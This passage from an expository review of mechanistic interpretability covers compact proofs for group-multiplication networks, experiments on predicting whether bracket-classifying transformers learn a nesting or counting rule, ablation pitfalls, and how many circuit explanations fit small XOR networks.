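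ARC concludes that proofs are too strict for large networks. Its "heuristic explanations" assume that unexplained errors are unrelated until someone points out a pattern. For the Max-of-K networks, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. However, the estimates can be wrong if the errors have a pattern nobody has found.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

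Researchers have also used compact proofs to examine two competing explanations of the same kind of network. The networks had learned to multiply elements of a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. For example, the 120 ways to reorder five objects form a group, and doing one reordering after another gives another reordering. A network receives two reorderings and must output their combination. Adding two digits and keeping the last digit of the sum is also group multiplication, so it can illustrate both explanations.

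Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and looks for the output whose matrix matches the product. For digits, the matrix for a can be a rotation by 36° × a. The rotations for 7 and 8 add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the rotation for 5. The network scores each candidate c by multiplying in the reverse rotation and adding up the diagonal entries, which gives

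2 cos(36° × (a + b − c)).

For 7 and 8, this is 2 for the correct answer 5, about 1.62 for 4 and 6, and −2 for 0.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, proposed that the network sorts the elements into equal-sized sets called cosets and works out which sets the answer belongs to. The digits, for example, can be sorted into even and odd, or into the pairs 0 and 5, 1 and 6, 2 and 7, 3 and 8, and 4 and 9. The last digit of 7 + 8 must be odd, because 7 is odd and 8 is even. It must also be 0 or 5, because adding a digit from the pair 2 and 7 to one from the pair 3 and 8 always gives a last digit of 0 or 5. Only 5 meets both conditions. Reorderings of five objects can be sorted by where the first object ends up, which gives five sets of 24.

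Both procedures give the right answers, and both groups supported their accounts with experiments on trained networks. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that the two mechanisms are inconsistent with each other, and that researchers had no systematic way to choose between them.

Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, used proofs to measure how much each account explained. They couldn't derive a useful guarantee of accuracy from either earlier account alone. They then found further structure in the weights that combined elements of both. In particular, the networks approximately preserve a symmetry of the task, so multiplying one input by a group element rearranges the output scores in roughly the corresponding way. For networks trained on reorderings of five objects, a proof based on the fuller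 account took about a third as long as running all 14,400 pairs of inputs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks.

The earlier accounts gave no bound, but each may still correctly describe part of the mechanism and leave out details that a proof needs. For the networks where the fuller account gave no strong guarantee, either the account or the proof could be at fault. The proofs still revealed a gap that the earlier experiments had not, because a proof has to allow for everything an explanation leaves out.

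### Short descriptions that are false

A short description can fit all the known data and still be wrong. Friedman and colleagues' simplified versions of bracket networks matched the originals on familiar patterns but diverged on new ones. Quirke and Barez's addition network gets some rare sums wrong. If a sample contains none of those sums, the explanation "it adds" fits perfectly. Describing the failures would make the explanation longer without improving its fit, so minimizing description length would select the false explanation.

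Simplicity is only one of the explanatory virtues that Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss, and there are also several ways to measure it. One can measure it by the number of things an explanation refers to, the number of bits it takes to write down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. They note that different measures can rank explanations differently.

The digit network's answers fit both "add the digits and drop the ten" and "count up from the first digit". Which description is shorter depends on the language they are written in. The first is shorter in a language with a symbol for addition, but the second is shorter in a language whose only arithmetic operation is "go to the next digit", because addition then has to be defined as repeated counting. The network uses the same procedure whichever language the explainer picks, so the shorter description isn't necessarily the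 true one.

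## Is correct prediction enough?

Someone who thinks the digit network counts, when it actually adds, will still predict all its answers. Researchers disagree about how much that mistake matters. Some want an explanation to describe the network's own steps, while others are satisfied if it predicts what the network will do on new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, defend the second aim with an experiment in which one aim was met without the other.

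### Predicting which rule a network follows

Li's group trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of round brackets is valid. Every valid string in the training data was properly nested, like "(())", and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like "(()". Two rules classify all of these strings correctly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point as the string is read from left to right. The rules give different answers only for strings such as "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but whose second closing bracket comes before its second opening one. The training data contained no such strings.

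Each network judged at least 99% of held-out familiar strings correctly, but the networks differed widely on 1,000 strings of the new kind. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule implies, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule implies. Another 18 accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket, although they can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it often fails on them.

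Li and colleagues predicted a network's behaviour on the new strings only from its attention on familiar ones. They call a position a violation if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones up to that point. In "())(", only the third position is a violation. At the end of the string, some attention heads gave every violation more attention than any non-violation, or gave every violation less. If a head did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position, they predicted that the network would follow the nesting rule.

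This worked well for the 180 networks with two or three layers. Of the networks with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the new strings. About a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head, so they must have applied the rule in some other way. No single-layer network had such a head or learned the nesting rule.

The researchers also tried to predict the rule from the networks' depth, number of heads and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), without looking inside them. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5.

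| Basis of the prediction | New networks, familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings worked much like a lookup table, giving the best predictions for combinations that had already occurred and almost useless ones for new combinations. The attention patterns predicted new combinations better. However, general statistics that don't measure violations, such as the largest attention weight, predicted slightly better than the heads that track violations. The idea that these networks track violations is easier to understand than the statistics, but its predictive success therefore gives little reason to think that it describes how the networks work.

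A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main one. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the correct question begins with "Does" but the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't". Li's group found that 59 of the networks had an early attention head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. The reported rates imply that about 45 of those 59 mostly chose the main auxiliary on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. The networks differed essentially only in their random seeds, so no one could have predicted this difference from their training settings.

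### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

If the heads that track violations also apply the nesting rule, disabling them should weaken the rule. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes the attention patterns and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

The result depended on the type of head. A violation-detecting head always gives more attention to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the string ends in a violation, and otherwise favours the other positions. The new strings end with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head favours the other positions on them. Networks with either type tended to follow the nesting rule. Removing the attention patterns made networks with violation-detecting heads reject fewer of the new strings, but made networks with sign-matching heads reject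 more. The presence of sign-matching heads was therefore good evidence that a network followed the nesting rule, even though these heads interfered with following it.

This reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. A real prediction could use only behaviour on familiar strings, and when they classified heads that way, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. This may be partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. The experiment shows that a head can predict a rule and work against it, but the heads used for the advance predictions mostly seem to have helped the rule.

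The heads in the question networks predicted the rule but had no measurable part in producing it. Ablating them changed the networks' accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

The bracket networks also show that ablations on familiar inputs can mislead. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so testing only those strings would have made the patterns seem unimportant. The correlation between the effects on familiar and new strings was just 0.24. Li's group suspects that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If so, an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

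Li and colleagues point out that other sciences also learn from correlations. In genetics, for example, studies have linked red hair to a different tolerance for painkillers. Hair colour could help a doctor predict how a patient will respond, even though dyeing the hair would not change the response. But researchers have to study many people to establish such a link, and Li's group similarly had hundreds of networks whose behaviour on new inputs it could check. A developer with one large model usually has no comparable set of networks, and Li's group accepts that the approach may be harder to apply there.

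### What is an explanation for?

Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar question. Realists hold that the things a theory describes, such as quarks and forces, exist, while instrumentalists hold that a theory only needs to predict what we observe, whether or not its parts correspond to anything. Li's group is instrumentalist about networks. They accept the claim that a network represents nesting if that claim correctly predicts the network's judgements. A realist about networks wants to know which steps the network actually carries out.

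Pragmatists judge an explanation by how useful it is for a particular purpose, such as prediction or control. The sign-matching heads, for example, help predict which rule a network follows, but they could mislead someone who wants the network to follow the nesting rule more closely, because strengthening those heads might make it follow the rule less closely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view, but warns that a method that does well on a practical benchmark still needs a randomized control.

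Realists and instrumentalists also disagreed in the online discussion of the cross-layer transcoder that replaced a two-step circuit with a lookup table. The reader who cared only about wrong predictions suggested trying inputs other than the 1s and −1s used in training. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should match the network on those inputs too, but replied that matching would not be enough. Two models could multiply any numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and their answers would be the same for every input. To multiply 12 by 13, the first might add 12 thirteen times, passing through 24 and 48, while the second adds 36 and 120.

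Relying on correct prediction is reasonable for someone who will only run the model and look at its answers. But nobody can try every input, and knowing the model's steps is one of the best reasons to trust a prediction about an untried one. Knowing the steps can also show where to look for errors. For example, if an addition network passes carries from digit to digit, it makes sense to test sums with long chains of carries, which is where Quirke and Barez's network failed. The steps matter even more to someone who plans to edit or retrain the model, since a change to the total after four additions would have no counterpart in the school method.

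### How many explanations fit one small network?

A realist needs evidence that points to a single explanation. A researcher defines a task by choosing the questions, the admissible explanations and the error measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the task identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest risk, or expected error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. More data of the same kind can't make a task identifiable, because explanations with equal risk will keep doing equally well.

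*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. The paper searches this network in two ways.

In the first search, they looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

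The second search started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where the algorithms' intermediate results might be. It found 159 placements with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. In another XOR network, four of the 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain length fitted perfectly.

When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are too low, because they include only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

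Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so they might also have fewer explanations, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. Méloux's group also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that gave the right results. The whole network has at least that many, because each of these circuits can be combined with the unchanged earlier layers.

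Some of the explanations in these counts are almost the same. In one circuit, for example, the output neuron depends on two earlier neurons, P and Q. On one interpretation, P is 1 if the circuit's inputs are equal, and Q is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The output neuron could then be computing either "not P" or "Q and not P".

| Inputs | P | Q | "Not P" | "Q and not P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
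| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two readings disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces. An intervention could produce this case by taking P's activation from the inputs 0 and 1 and Q's from the inputs 1 and 1. The network's output would then rule out one of the readings. Many of the 45,543 explanations might fail tests of this kind. The 159 placements are more troubling because they had already passed interchange interventions, though these changed only one intermediate result at a time.

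Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. A pragmatist can use whichever is convenient. For researchers who want a single explanation, the group suggests stricter criteria, such as accounting for every part of the network and justifying any omissions on causal grounds. The group also argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

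### Too many explanations or too many pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why a task may not be identifiable. One is underspecification, where the data are too limited to choose between the explanations the researcher allows, such as the 10^40 tables that fit the 60 known digit pairs. The usual remedy is to allow fewer explanations, which risks excluding the true one.

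The other reason is overdetermination, which means that the network contains several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X. A researcher tests three circuits, each time setting every unit outside the circuit being tested to 0.

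| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the network on both possible inputs, so telling them apart requires a different kind of test, such as setting A or B directly. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 eliminates the circuit that contains only B, since it can't respond to a change in A. Setting B to 1 eliminates the circuit that contains only A.

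If at least one admissible explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only reduce the number that do, and dropping questions can only increase it, so a researcher can't make a task identifiable by asking fewer questions. The interventions that will separate the pathways are obvious in this example, but they usually aren't in a large network, especially if different pathways operate on different inputs. When researchers can't separate the remaining explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them ("either pathway is enough") instead of picking one.

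### Explanatory virtues as tie-breakers

When theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the one that is simpler or explains more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science and apply them to interpretability. They hold that an explanation with more of these virtues is more likely to be correct, other things being equal. The three they consider most important for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

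Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation assigns to data that were unavailable when researchers devised it. It is the same as the held-out test, and it can't distinguish explanations that agree on every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that researchers give it little attention in circuit analysis. They also criticize circuit analysis for treating each task separately, when the same parts might account for several tasks.

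An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it raises the score

log(probability of the known data under E) − complexity of E.

The test is meant to exclude explanations that anyone could adjust to fit any result, but a lookup table can pass it. One example is the table of the digit network's 60 known answers. With both terms measured in bits, deleting an entry shortens the table by 3.32 bits but leaves ten possible answers for that pair, which lowers the first term by the same amount. Changing an entry makes the known data impossible, and adding one lengthens the table without improving its fit. No small edit raises the score, so the table counts as hard to vary, although the addition rule scores 189 bits higher. The test compares an explanation only with its close neighbours, and the table's close neighbours don't include the rule.

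Simplicity favours the rule over the table, but it doesn't identify the right circuit in the network with two pathways. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are equally small. Swapping A and B turns each circuit into the other and leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats the two units alike must rank the circuits equally. Preferring smaller circuits also rules out the circuit with both units, the only one that predicts the interventions correctly. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

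Simplicity is a more promising guide if training favours simple solutions, because the simplest explanation is then more likely to be what the network learned. The bracket networks offer limited support for this. Weight decay pushed them towards consistent rules, since all 18 networks that judged new strings by the first bracket were trained without it. But weight decay favoured the counting rule in networks with one or three layers and the nesting rule in networks with two. Counting is the shorter rule to write down regardless of the number of layers, so picking the shorter rule would have been a poor way to tell what the two-layer networks had learned.
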